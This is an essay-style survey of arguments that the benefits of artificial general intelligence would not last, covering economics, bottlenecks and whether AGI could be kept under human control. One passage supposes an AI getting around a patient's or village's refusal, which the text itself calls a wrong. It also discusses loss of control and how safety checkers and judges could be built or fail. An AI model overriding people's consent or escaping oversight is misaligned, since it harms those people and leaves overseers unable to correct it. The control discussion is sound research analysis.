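# Arguments that the benefits of artificial general intelligence would not last

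## What general AI is expected to bring, and the claim that it will not last

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly everything a capable person can do with their mind. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are all trying to build one, and their leaders expect it to cure diseases, speed up science and make most things cheap. Some critics argue that these benefits would be illusory, meaning that they would never arrive or would leave people no better off in the long run than they would have been without AGI. The critics' arguments come from computer science, evolutionary theory, economics, psychology and the study of catastrophes. They are mostly independent, so the economic arguments could hold even if the mathematical ones were wrong.

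Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) requires only that AI match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) requires it to match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, The Free Press Journal, 2026). All of these definitions concern thinking, so a system could meet them and still be unable to pour concrete or run a clinical trial by itself.

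A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Narrow AI works in a single domain, such as translation or the prediction of protein structure. An AI system is aligned if it does what its makers, or people in general, want. These two standards can differ, since a system could serve its owner faithfully and everybody else badly. Shah and colleagues use the makers' standard, calling a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.

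### The promised benefits

Shah and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Google DeepMind, devote a section of their April 2025 safety paper to the benefits of artificial general intelligence. They list higher living standards across the world, deeper knowledge, and lower barriers to innovation.

AGI would raise living standards partly through economic growth, by making innovation faster and cheaper. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that each dollar spent on research returns at least four dollars to society, and plausibly more than twenty once health benefits and spillovers between countries are included. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined AGI raising everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country, at the 88th percentile there. That would take a tenfold increase in world GDP, and Russell valued the extra income at about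 13,500 trillion dollars. AGI could also raise living standards more directly, by improving education and medicine. Even before the COVID-19 pandemic, an estimated 57 percent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read a simple text. If every child in the world reached basic skills, GDP in 2100 would be 56 percent higher than on the present path. AGI could tutor such children individually, and in medicine it could improve diagnosis and speed up the search for drugs.

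AGI is expected to add to knowledge because a laboratory can copy it. Many copies could work on one problem at once, digest whole fields of literature and run experiments through robots. As an early sign, Shah and colleagues point to a deep-learning project that found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. Finally, lower barriers to innovation would let individuals and small organisations take on problems that once needed a large institution.

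Some of this evidence bears on AGI only loosely. The 56 percent is an estimate of what basic schooling for all would be worth, and gives little indication of how much of that AGI would bring about. The system that found the crystals was a narrow AI. The claim that growth would improve welfare relies on a historical correlation that Shah and colleagues expect to continue. They say AGI could raise living standards if deployed "safely, widely and cost-effectively", and most of the dispute is about whether this main condition can hold, and for how long.

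Shah and colleagues believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, provided developers take proper precautions. But their paper leaves out what they call structural risks, the harms that arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. It also postpones the risks peculiar to superintelligence. These limits are fair for a paper on technical safety, but several of the arguments against lasting benefits depend on those interactions, and the paper's judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks does not take them into account.

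The heads of the companies promise more. Hassabis foresees "an era of radical abundance", with cures for terrible diseases, much longer lives, new sources of energy, and then travel to the stars. Lindsay (2025) quotes this forecast at length, with some scorn, in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. According to Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, Hassabis thought the colonising could begin in 2030. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicts less change to daily life. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s while people still love their families and swim in lakes. He adds that with good governance as well, people could in theory have anything else. By December 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*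 (2026), he was speaking of a "new renaissance" and predicting that OpenAI's next models would help to discover new science.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the good that powerful AI could do for health, poverty, government and work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his hope, from that essay, that democracies might turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage over autocracies. It also quotes his later forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. That forecast covers only what AI will be able to do, so even if it came true, it would still be an open question who would gain from the AI's work and for how long.

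### Landry's claim

The philosopher Forrest Landry bluntly put the opposite view on Jim Rutt's podcast in March 2023, on the day OpenAI released its paper on the language model GPT-4. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, he holds that narrow AI brings real benefits but general AI brings none. The gains people hope for from general AI may seem to be there for a short time, he argues, but in the longer run none of them materialise.

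Rutt answered with a view he associated with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, that AGI is the last invention people need to make because it could then make all the others. Landry agreed that an AGI could do whatever is possible, but denied that it would do so for the sake of human beings. Rutt then offered the milder position that a misaligned AGI might or might not benefit anyone, which Landry rejected as too weak. He thinks misalignment is guaranteed, for reasons drawn from mathematics and physics, and expects it to end in the permanent loss of all life.

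His threshold for generality is low. Any system that can respond across many domains qualifies, and he was ready to call GPT-4 general in that sense. By that definition, the short period of apparent benefit may have begun years ago. He did not say in that exchange how many years it would last, so the claim is hard to test, since each good year that passes is compatible with it.

The claim is also universal, so a single lasting benefit would refute it. If an AGI helped to eradicate malaria, people would keep that benefit whatever happened to wages or politics afterwards, as long as humanity survived. Landry's version therefore depends on its prediction of catastrophe. Weaker versions, which hold that most of the gains would fade or would not reach most people, don't require AGI to kill anyone and are on the whole easier to defend.

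### Five ways for a benefit to fail

The mechanisms that might defeat a benefit are easier to keep apart with small cases in view.

- The gain never arrives. Altman has supplied an example himself. He remarked in July 2026 that the four-hour working week never came, for all the progress in technology, and that people would be busier still in a world with superintelligence, as 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, reported in Chinese.
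- The gain goes to machines or to a few people. A city opens a tram line, the district becomes a better place to live, and rents go up by about as much as the tram is worth to the tenants. The landlords keep the difference. With AGI the landlord's part could fall to whoever owns the systems, or to the systems themselves if they come to control resources.
- Competition uses the gain up. Two shops on the same street start opening until midnight to win each other's customers. Neither wins any, and now both owners work nights.
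- The gain arrives and does not improve lives. A family moves to a bigger house after a pay rise, and two years later is about as content as it was before.
- The gain ends in catastrophe. A cheap stove heats a cottage well for ten winters and burns it down in the eleventh.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Altman's missing leisure might belong with the shops, since technology may have saved the hours, only for competition between workers and between firms to fill them again. The mechanism still matters because the remedies differ. A city can tax the landlords and the shopkeepers can agree on a closing time, but nobody can do much for the cottage after the fire.

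Landry's own position joins two of the five. The gains go to the machines, and then everything else goes too.

### What the claim is not

The claim that AGI's benefits would be illusory assumes, at least for the sake of argument, that developers succeed in building it, and concerns what happens afterwards. Whether anyone can build it is a separate question. Lindsay, who studies technology and security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at roughly zero. He argues that computers do not care about anything, and that judgement, with its goals and values, remains a human function.

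Fisher and Severini distinguish the related questions of whether AGI will transform society and whether the change will help or harm, and they treat the first as logically prior. On the first question, they contrast "transformationalists", who expect profound change, with "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. By this definition Landry is a transformationalist, as are Hassabis and Altman, whose hopes he rejects. Only the argument that the gains never arrive falls partly in both camps, since one can believe that AGI is possible and still expect hospitals and building sites to change slowly.

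The claim that AGI is dangerous also differs from the claim that its benefits would not last. Shah and colleagues accept that AGI could do severe harm to humanity, but they want to build it with safeguards because of its expected benefits. They think better safety work makes those benefits more likely. Critics of the benefits argue that they are not worth pursuing or would not last. If the critics are right, safety work is much less useful as a route to abundance, though it might still prevent deaths.

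Most of the five failures need no accident and no hostile machine. The doctrines that Amadori and colleagues find among experts illustrate this fairly well. Under the "extinction doctrine", people lose control of superintelligence and then die out or lose their power for good. Under the "dominance doctrine", the builders keep full control, and the first of them gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The "replacement doctrine" is milder still: AI takes over many human tasks, the economy continues in recognisable form, and wealth may become concentrated among a few people. The second and third futures include large benefits, but it is far from clear that most people would receive them.

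### The test of comparison

One question can serve for all the arguments: are people better off, over generations, than they would have been without AGI?

The benefits of AGI are measured by comparing a world that has it with a world that doesn't, rather than with the present. A world without AGI would still have narrow AI, ordinary research and ordinary growth. Shah and colleagues liken Russell's tenfold rise in GDP to the gains the world made between 1820 and 2010. A tenfold rise over 190 years is about 1.2 percent a year. At that pace a world without AGI would reach the same income in another 190 years, and at 2 percent a year it would take about 116. So even if AGI delivered the whole increase within a decade, part of the benefit would be getting it a century or two early. That would be an enormous benefit to everyone who lives in between, but the size of the gain for their distant descendants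 depends on how each world develops after that.

A world without AGI could still suffer wars and pandemics, and if AGI would have prevented one of them, that counts in its favour. Critics bias the comparison if they assume that nothing else would go wrong without AGI, as do enthusiasts who compare a future with AGI to today's poverty.

"People" here means human beings, so a future with flourishing machines but few humans would not meet the test. "Better off" covers health, freedom and how well people's lives go for them; income is at best an indirect sign of this. "Over generations" means that a single good or bad decade cannot settle the question. This last condition is the most contestable, because someone who is ill now may care far more about a cure in 2035 than about conditions in 2200, and a test that spans generations gives that person's claim less weight than they would.

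### Why the question has become pressing

In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he was saying two to three years, which would put it in 2028 or 2029. The Free Press Journal notes that outlets cite different figures for his earlier estimates, so it is uncertain exactly how they changed. He has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. The forecast is evidence of what a leading developer expects, or wants others to expect, but it does not establish when AGI will arrive.

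Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs, raised 2.1 billion dollars in 2026. The company must still show in patients that its drug candidates are safe and that they work. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

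OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026 with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, and say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. They still promise great benefits, but now only if people stay in control, a condition Landry thinks no one can meet.

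## Whether more intelligence would solve the problems it is meant to solve

People could stay in control of AGI, as Altman and Brockman require, and still be disappointed if a lack of intelligence isn't what keeps them from the promised benefits. A town without clean water, for example, usually needs money, pipes and an honest water board, and any engineer could already say what to build. Critics who take this view mostly accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AGI would be very capable. They think something else is in short supply, such as political agreement, laboratory time or patients willing to join a trial.

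### Problems of agreement

Critics often use climate change as their example. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has dismissed the climate impact of AI data centres, arguing that people cannot coordinate well enough to solve climate change and that AGI offers the best chance in the long run. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry's effects on society, answers that this reasoning treats climate change as a technical problem and leaves out political will, cooperation between countries, and the money to rebuild homes and house refugees.

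More broadly, the institute complains that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". People who promoted earlier technical fixes had to show how the technology would solve the problem, but nobody has to explain how AGI would. The promise of AGI can also displace other public spending. A government that believes AGI is about to make all the discoveries may decide that it no longer needs to fund science. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, notice a similar habit among writers who expect AGI to remove the faults of human institutions and leave only progress.

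*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University, argues that intelligence does not lie on a single scale, so anyone who expects superintelligence to end poverty has to say which abilities would do it. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities that mostly serve them well, and an extra ability can be a burden if it takes more energy or brings in more information than the animal has time to sort. A system with every possible ability might find the answer, but nobody knows how to build one, and it could need so much computing time that its solution to climate change came too late. A more limited system could arrive sooner, but its makers would have to limit it without removing whatever ability the solution required, and they might not know which one that was.

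The chapter is most persuasive on coordination. Problems such as climate change persist partly because many people and organisations act in their own short-term interest, and somebody has to persuade them to act differently. According to the chapter, a solution must work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone. Such a solution may not exist. The chapter therefore concludes that it would be reckless to worsen climate change now in the hope of building a superintelligence that might later reverse it.

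"Acceptable to everyone" is too strict a standard, since hardly any law or vaccine has met it. An invention can also change what is in people's interest. If a new battery makes solar power cheaper than coal at night, a power company will switch without much persuasion. The chapter accepts that a superintelligence might find something of this kind, and argues only that nobody can count on it. That is a fair objection to Schmidt's gamble, but a weaker one to the hope of curing Alzheimer's disease, where the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to stop it.

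### A goal that nobody has specified

In their International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Among these traps, researchers wrongly assume that they share a goal because they use the same word, and they design experiments around ideas so vague that no result could count against them. They also present political choices as technical ones, end up with goals set by luck or money, and exclude communities and experts who could have helped them choose better.

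The remaining trap, which the paper calls "generality debt", is the most relevant to the promised benefits. A laboratory that expects its system to do everything can put off deciding what the system is for, who will use it and how to check that it works. Somebody still has to do that work later, when it takes more effort.

Some definitions of AGI are based on economic value and do not require progress on problems such as disease or illiteracy. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company could build such systems and do nothing for a disease whose patients have no money. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft went further and defined AGI as AI that can create 100 billion dollars in profits.

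The institute also gives an example of what can go wrong when people with AI skills stand in for specialists. A group of researchers reported in *Nature* that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon replied that the group had missed systematic errors in the results. One disputed paper is weak evidence of what AGI could do, and a better system might have caught the errors itself. But someone with the right knowledge had to check the results, and ten times as many claimed discoveries would require ten times as much checking.

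Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to choose specific goals, try several approaches and include more people in the choice. This is good advice for a research field, but it leaves open whether AGI would be useful if someone built it, since scientists have often found useful things while pursuing poorly chosen goals.

### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a more exact version of the argument. People's desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than they had in the 1970s, yet people aren't 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. He calls such steps weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

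A clinic can serve as a simple case. Half of its costs go on mental work, such as reading scans, planning treatment and filling in forms, and the other half on hands-on care. Count the present amount of each kind of work as 1. If the two combine as a harmonic mean, then

output = 1 / (0.5/mental work + 0.5/hands-on care)

which today comes to 1. With ten times as much mental work and the same amount of care, output rises to 1.82. With a thousand times as much it rises to 1.998. It never goes above 2, however much mental work the clinic can get.

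More generally, suppose that some tasks become free and unlimited while the amount of everything else stays the same. If those tasks make up a share *a* of today's costs, output rises to at most 1/(1 − *a*) times its current level. The limit is 2 times if they make up half of costs, 10 times for 90 percent and 100 times for 99 percent. Counting tasks can be misleading because *a* is a share of costs. A hospital could automate 90 of the 100 tasks on a list and still have most of its wage bill left.

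The harmonic mean is one case of a formula that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply to the American economy. The formula depends on the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of one half. Below that, the ceiling is lower. Between one half and 1, the ceiling is 1/(1 − a) raised to the power e/(1 − e). At 1 or more there is no ceiling, since enough of one task can always make up for a shortage of another.

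| Share of today's costs that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

All these ceilings depend on the amount of the other work staying fixed. If the clinic's clerks and radiologists retrained as nurses and did the job equally well, hands-on care would double, and output could rise fourfold instead of twofold.

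Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, and GDP would rise by less than 2 percent even if everything software does now became infinitely productive. They then suppose that AI does half of all paid work with infinite productivity. Since about two thirds of GDP goes to labour, this amounts to a third of the economy, and GDP rises by only 18 percent. This figure leaves out whatever the displaced workers would add by moving into other jobs, and it depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.75, the same automation would more than triple GDP.

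They have some evidence for the low value. A survey of many studies found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. Computers' share of all income also fits a low value. It was about 4.3 percent at the peak of the dot-com boom and is about 3 percent now, although computing power has grown enormously. If cheap computing could easily have replaced other things, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

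An AGI might find ways to avoid a slow task altogether, much as simulating an aircraft reduces the hours engineers need in a wind tunnel. The record of ordinary computers is decent evidence about the past, but it gives little idea of how often that would happen.

### Growth under weak links

Machines' contribution to past growth is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no more tasks, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. In a February seminar, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attributed around half of economic growth to automation. By a narrower definition the contribution is zero, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine at the point when the two cost the same, and the gains come afterwards as the machine improves.

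Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. By their main estimate, machines get better at a task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The estimate therefore depends heavily on an AI system's answers, and the economists say their numbers are preliminary.

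They also simulate two futures. In the slow one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate seen across American business. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. In the fast one, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

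Even if some tasks always need a person, the gains from automating the others remain. If 95 percent of costs disappeared, output would rise to about 3.6 times its original level at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Growth would later slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work, about half a percent a year in the simulation, but output would already be much higher. Weak links are therefore a reason to expect smaller or later benefits than the companies promise, but not a reason to expect those benefits to be lost.

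Jones still thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and he considers faster growth a real possibility once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

### When machines can do every task

The ceiling disappears when a reaches 100 percent, because no slow steps remain. AGI could by definition do nearly all mental work, and Jones also considers the case where advanced robots do the physical work. Anyone who still expects a limit has to name something that neither AGI nor robots could supply.

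Income cannot be infinite, so something must limit it. The simulation produces infinite income only because its equations do not limit land, ore or sunlight. The practical disagreement is about which limits would matter soon and how far AGI could loosen them.

Materials are probably the easiest to deal with. Robots could mine more copper, and better chemistry could reduce the amount needed. Land is harder, since nobody can make more of it in the center of a built-up city like Paris. Laws can change quickly when voters want what a new technology offers, and very slowly when they don't. Consent depends entirely on people. A patient may refuse an experimental drug, and a village may refuse a reservoir. An AI system that got around their refusal would remove the bottleneck, but it would also wrong the people it was meant to help.

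Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A good enough robot could do the wiring. Sport is likely to stay human for longer because spectators want to watch people, and some parents will want a human teacher for the kindergarten class. If a weak link remains because people prefer to have a human do the job, they are giving up output for something they want, and it would be odd to count that output as a benefit that AGI failed to deliver.

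Experiments are the hardest case to judge, and much of the hope for medicine depends on them.

### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts that such limits exist but still expects enormous benefits. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He finds it implausible either that this system would transform the world within days or that it would add very little.

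He borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. Extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, so the marginal return to pilots is zero. He proposes asking the same about intelligence, by looking at how much being smarter helps with a task and what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can achieve. First, the outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and when each experiment depends on the last, the series can go no faster than its slowest steps allow. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are chaotic, and even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, people set limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He mentions nuclear power and supersonic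 flight as technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Fifth, nobody can break the laws of physics.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time as AI finds ways around them, though he thinks some will always remain. AI might, for example, learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, help build the bigger particle accelerator, or find ways to improve the clinical trial system.

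Biology is his main example. By his rough estimate, more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year. These discoveries are broad tools and techniques such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, so AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

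He gives several reasons. A very small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known of the CRISPR sequences in bacteria since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realised that this part of the bacterial immune system could edit genes. Successful projects were often small or began as afterthoughts, so money can't have been the main limit. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them at the same time.

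Some of this relies on hindsight. CRISPR's use looks obvious now because we know which of the many oddities of bacteria turned out to matter. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may be more skilled, but they also attract better students and more funding after their first success. Amodei trained as a scientist and has worked in biology, so his impressions are some evidence, though he runs a company that sells AI. He describes his predictions as guesses that could easily be wrong.

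His point about working in parallel is harder to dismiss. Suppose that every new treatment takes ten years to test, and that AI increases the number of promising candidates tenfold. The first extra treatments still arrive ten years later. After that, ten times as many arrive every year, provided that hospitals can find enough doctors and volunteers to test them all. So a slow step delays the gains without making them smaller if many projects can go through it at once. A shortage of doctors and volunteers could still limit the gains, unless AI reduces the need for them or gets better at picking which candidates to test.

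The delay also affects some treatments more than others. Researchers can find out within weeks whether an antibiotic clears an infection. A drug meant to add thirty years of healthy life is much harder to test within Amodei's 5 to 10 years, unless an early sign in the body reliably predicts the result. Long trials would only delay such a drug, but many people who are old today would die before they could receive it.

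Some readers find Amodei too cautious. A contributor to the LessWrong page *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks cannot be bypassed. That doubt is reasonable for any particular bottleneck, but a treatment has to get past all of them, so a single remaining one is enough to delay it.

### How slowly people take up a technology

A discovery that works still has to reach people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work, illustrates these stages with legal research. One company invents a better language model, another turns it into a research tool for lawyers, and then someone has to convince law firms to adopt it. According to the review,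 Narayanan and Kapoor think most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, with a little innovation, and that diffusion is still a long way off.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. Hospitals, courts and schools have good reason to adopt AI slowly, since they need to know who is responsible when a system makes a mistake.

AGI might shorten parts of this process. People had to turn earlier machines into products and train staff to use them, whereas an AGI could write the legal tool, install it and teach the lawyers to use it. It would be harder for an AGI to get the partners to trust the results sooner, or to speed up a court's decision about who pays for an error. New firms without old habits could take customers from slow ones, though probably less easily in medicine or law, where a newcomer needs a licence.

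*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, grants that the effects of AI may be gradual at first. But it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from this, because a slow start does not make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and interprets Narayanan as expecting something very like AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of their work. If that reading is right, he disagrees with the optimists mainly about timing, and slow diffusion delays the benefits of AGI but does not prevent them.

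Forecasts of economic growth now differ widely on dates. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist draws the title's conclusion from Jones's essay. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites economists' forecasts that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. He attributes the gap between economists and AI developers largely to weak links.

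Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts faster growth than Jones does. The blogger found much of a talk by Jones sensible, but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. The economy would double in less than three years at 30 percent and in less than six at 13 percent. Doubling takes about 35 years at the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. The blogger expects machines to take over the remaining tasks much earlier than Jones is willing to assume.

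Growth statistics may not show for a long time whether machines will eventually do everything or some tasks will always need a person. In the slow simulation by Jones and Tonetti, the economies with these two outcomes look the same for the next 75 years.

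## Whether a general AI could be kept serving people

Even without any bottlenecks, people would benefit from AGI only as long as it worked on their behalf, and Landry argues that no one could keep it doing so. He thinks its makers would lose the ability to steer it, even if they began with good intentions and great care. His argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

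In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, a conversation from the end of March 2023, he lists five things that lasting safety needs. Suppose that a city wants a general AI to run its water supply. By Landry's standard, the engineers would have to:

- know the inputs, meaning everything that sensors, residents and other computers might send to the system;
- model how the system works inside;
- predict what it would do with those inputs before it does it;
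- compare the predicted actions with some standard of what is safe and good for the city;
- constrain the system, by blocking either the dangerous inputs or the dangerous actions.

The engineers need not do any of these five things perfectly, but they have to do each well enough, much as aviation regulators require an aircraft to be safe in most conditions for as long as it flies. Landry believes that nobody can do any of the five well enough, and that failing at one would make the system unsafe. Some of the reasons are mathematical and others are physical, such as the limit that quantum mechanics places on measuring a particle's position and momentum together.

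The physical limits apply equally to the pumps, which engineers keep safe without knowing where each electron is, so those limits alone don't rule out control. Meeting one of the five requirements can also partly make up for not meeting another. A farmer who can't predict a bull can build a strong fence, and a mechanical stop on a valve keeps the water pressure within limits whatever the software does. It is much harder to contain something that is more intelligent than the builder and has to act in many different ways to be useful, so Landry's list still describes the difficulty well.

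### Rice's theorem

Landry's main mathematical support is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has such a property.

For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete your photos. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes your photos if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether such a number exists, and a perfect checker would settle the question. You could also replace the search with any other harmless program and have your photos deleted when it finishes, so the checker would tell you whether that program ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that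 no procedure can do this for every program.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains where the contradiction comes from. Someone could write a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. The program would misbehave if the checker called it safe and behave well if the checker called it unsafe, so the checker would be wrong either way.

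On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry compares the problem to receiving a message from an alien civilisation. We would like to know whether the message is harmful before we read it, because reading it exposes us to the risk, but no method can determine this for every possible message.

The makers of an AGI choose what they build, so they don't have to judge every possible program. This is the main point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. It replies to computer scientists who had used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Researchers have also proved that an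 entire operating system was correctly implemented.

The computer scientists had anticipated this reply. They assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself, in which case its safety would depend on the safety of those programs. CSER answers that its makers could design a superintelligence not to run arbitrary programs, and that it wouldn't need to run them to solve the problems people care about. Fox (2024) also disputes the computer scientists' use of Rice's theorem, which *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* finds does not in general support their conclusion. The paper bases this finding on a separate formal theory of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral.

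### Checkable programs

A safety checker is possible if it can return "undetermined" for some programs. A cautious buyer would run only the programs that pass. The checker would reject many safe programs, and it is not known whether any program that passes could be as capable as an AGI.

Melo and colleagues suggest two ways of building systems that would pass. Engineers could start with parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which gives an endless supply of proven systems. Alternatively, they could add a judge, a second program that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. This works for any system that always finishes its calculation, provided the judge can recognise a bad output. The main difficulty is writing the judge. It is easy to write one that keeps a drug dose below a fixed limit, but nobody knows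 how to write one that can determine whether a new tax law will still serve people well in fifty years.

Many neural networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers and then stop. In principle, someone could check such a network by trying every possible input, but this is impractical even for small inputs. An input of 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, has around 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

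The guarantee can also disappear when engineers run a checkable system in a loop. An AI agent acts, looks at the result and acts again, perhaps without end, so a judge that approves single outputs may never evaluate the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee by forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, though they accept that this makes the agent less capable.

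Some people dismiss these results because Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and real computers are finite. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure, and concludes that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably, even across finite hardware. This is a strong result about all finite machines taken together. A developer certifying a single machine could give up completeness and accept that some safe designs will never receive a certificate.

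Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that modify themselves, since a safety certificate for one version may not apply to the next. The developer could allow only changes that come with a new proof of safety. This would probably exclude many changes that would make the system more capable, so there is a trade-off between safety and generality.

CSER's reply is convincing about what is possible in principle, but AI companies do not build their leading systems to allow proofs of this kind. They write a training procedure, which then sets billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can determine just by reading them. In this respect, a large language model is more like Landry's alien message than a program that prints one sentence. Rice's theorem does not show that a safe AGI is impossible, but the companies would have to change their methods a great deal to prove that theirs was safe.

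### Bridges and tests

Rutt objected that nobody can guarantee the safety of a bridge either. No engineer would try to design one to survive a 500-mile-an-hour wind or a magnitude 11 earthquake directly beneath it. Engineers reduce the risk until it is low enough to go ahead, and he thinks people should treat AI safety the same way.

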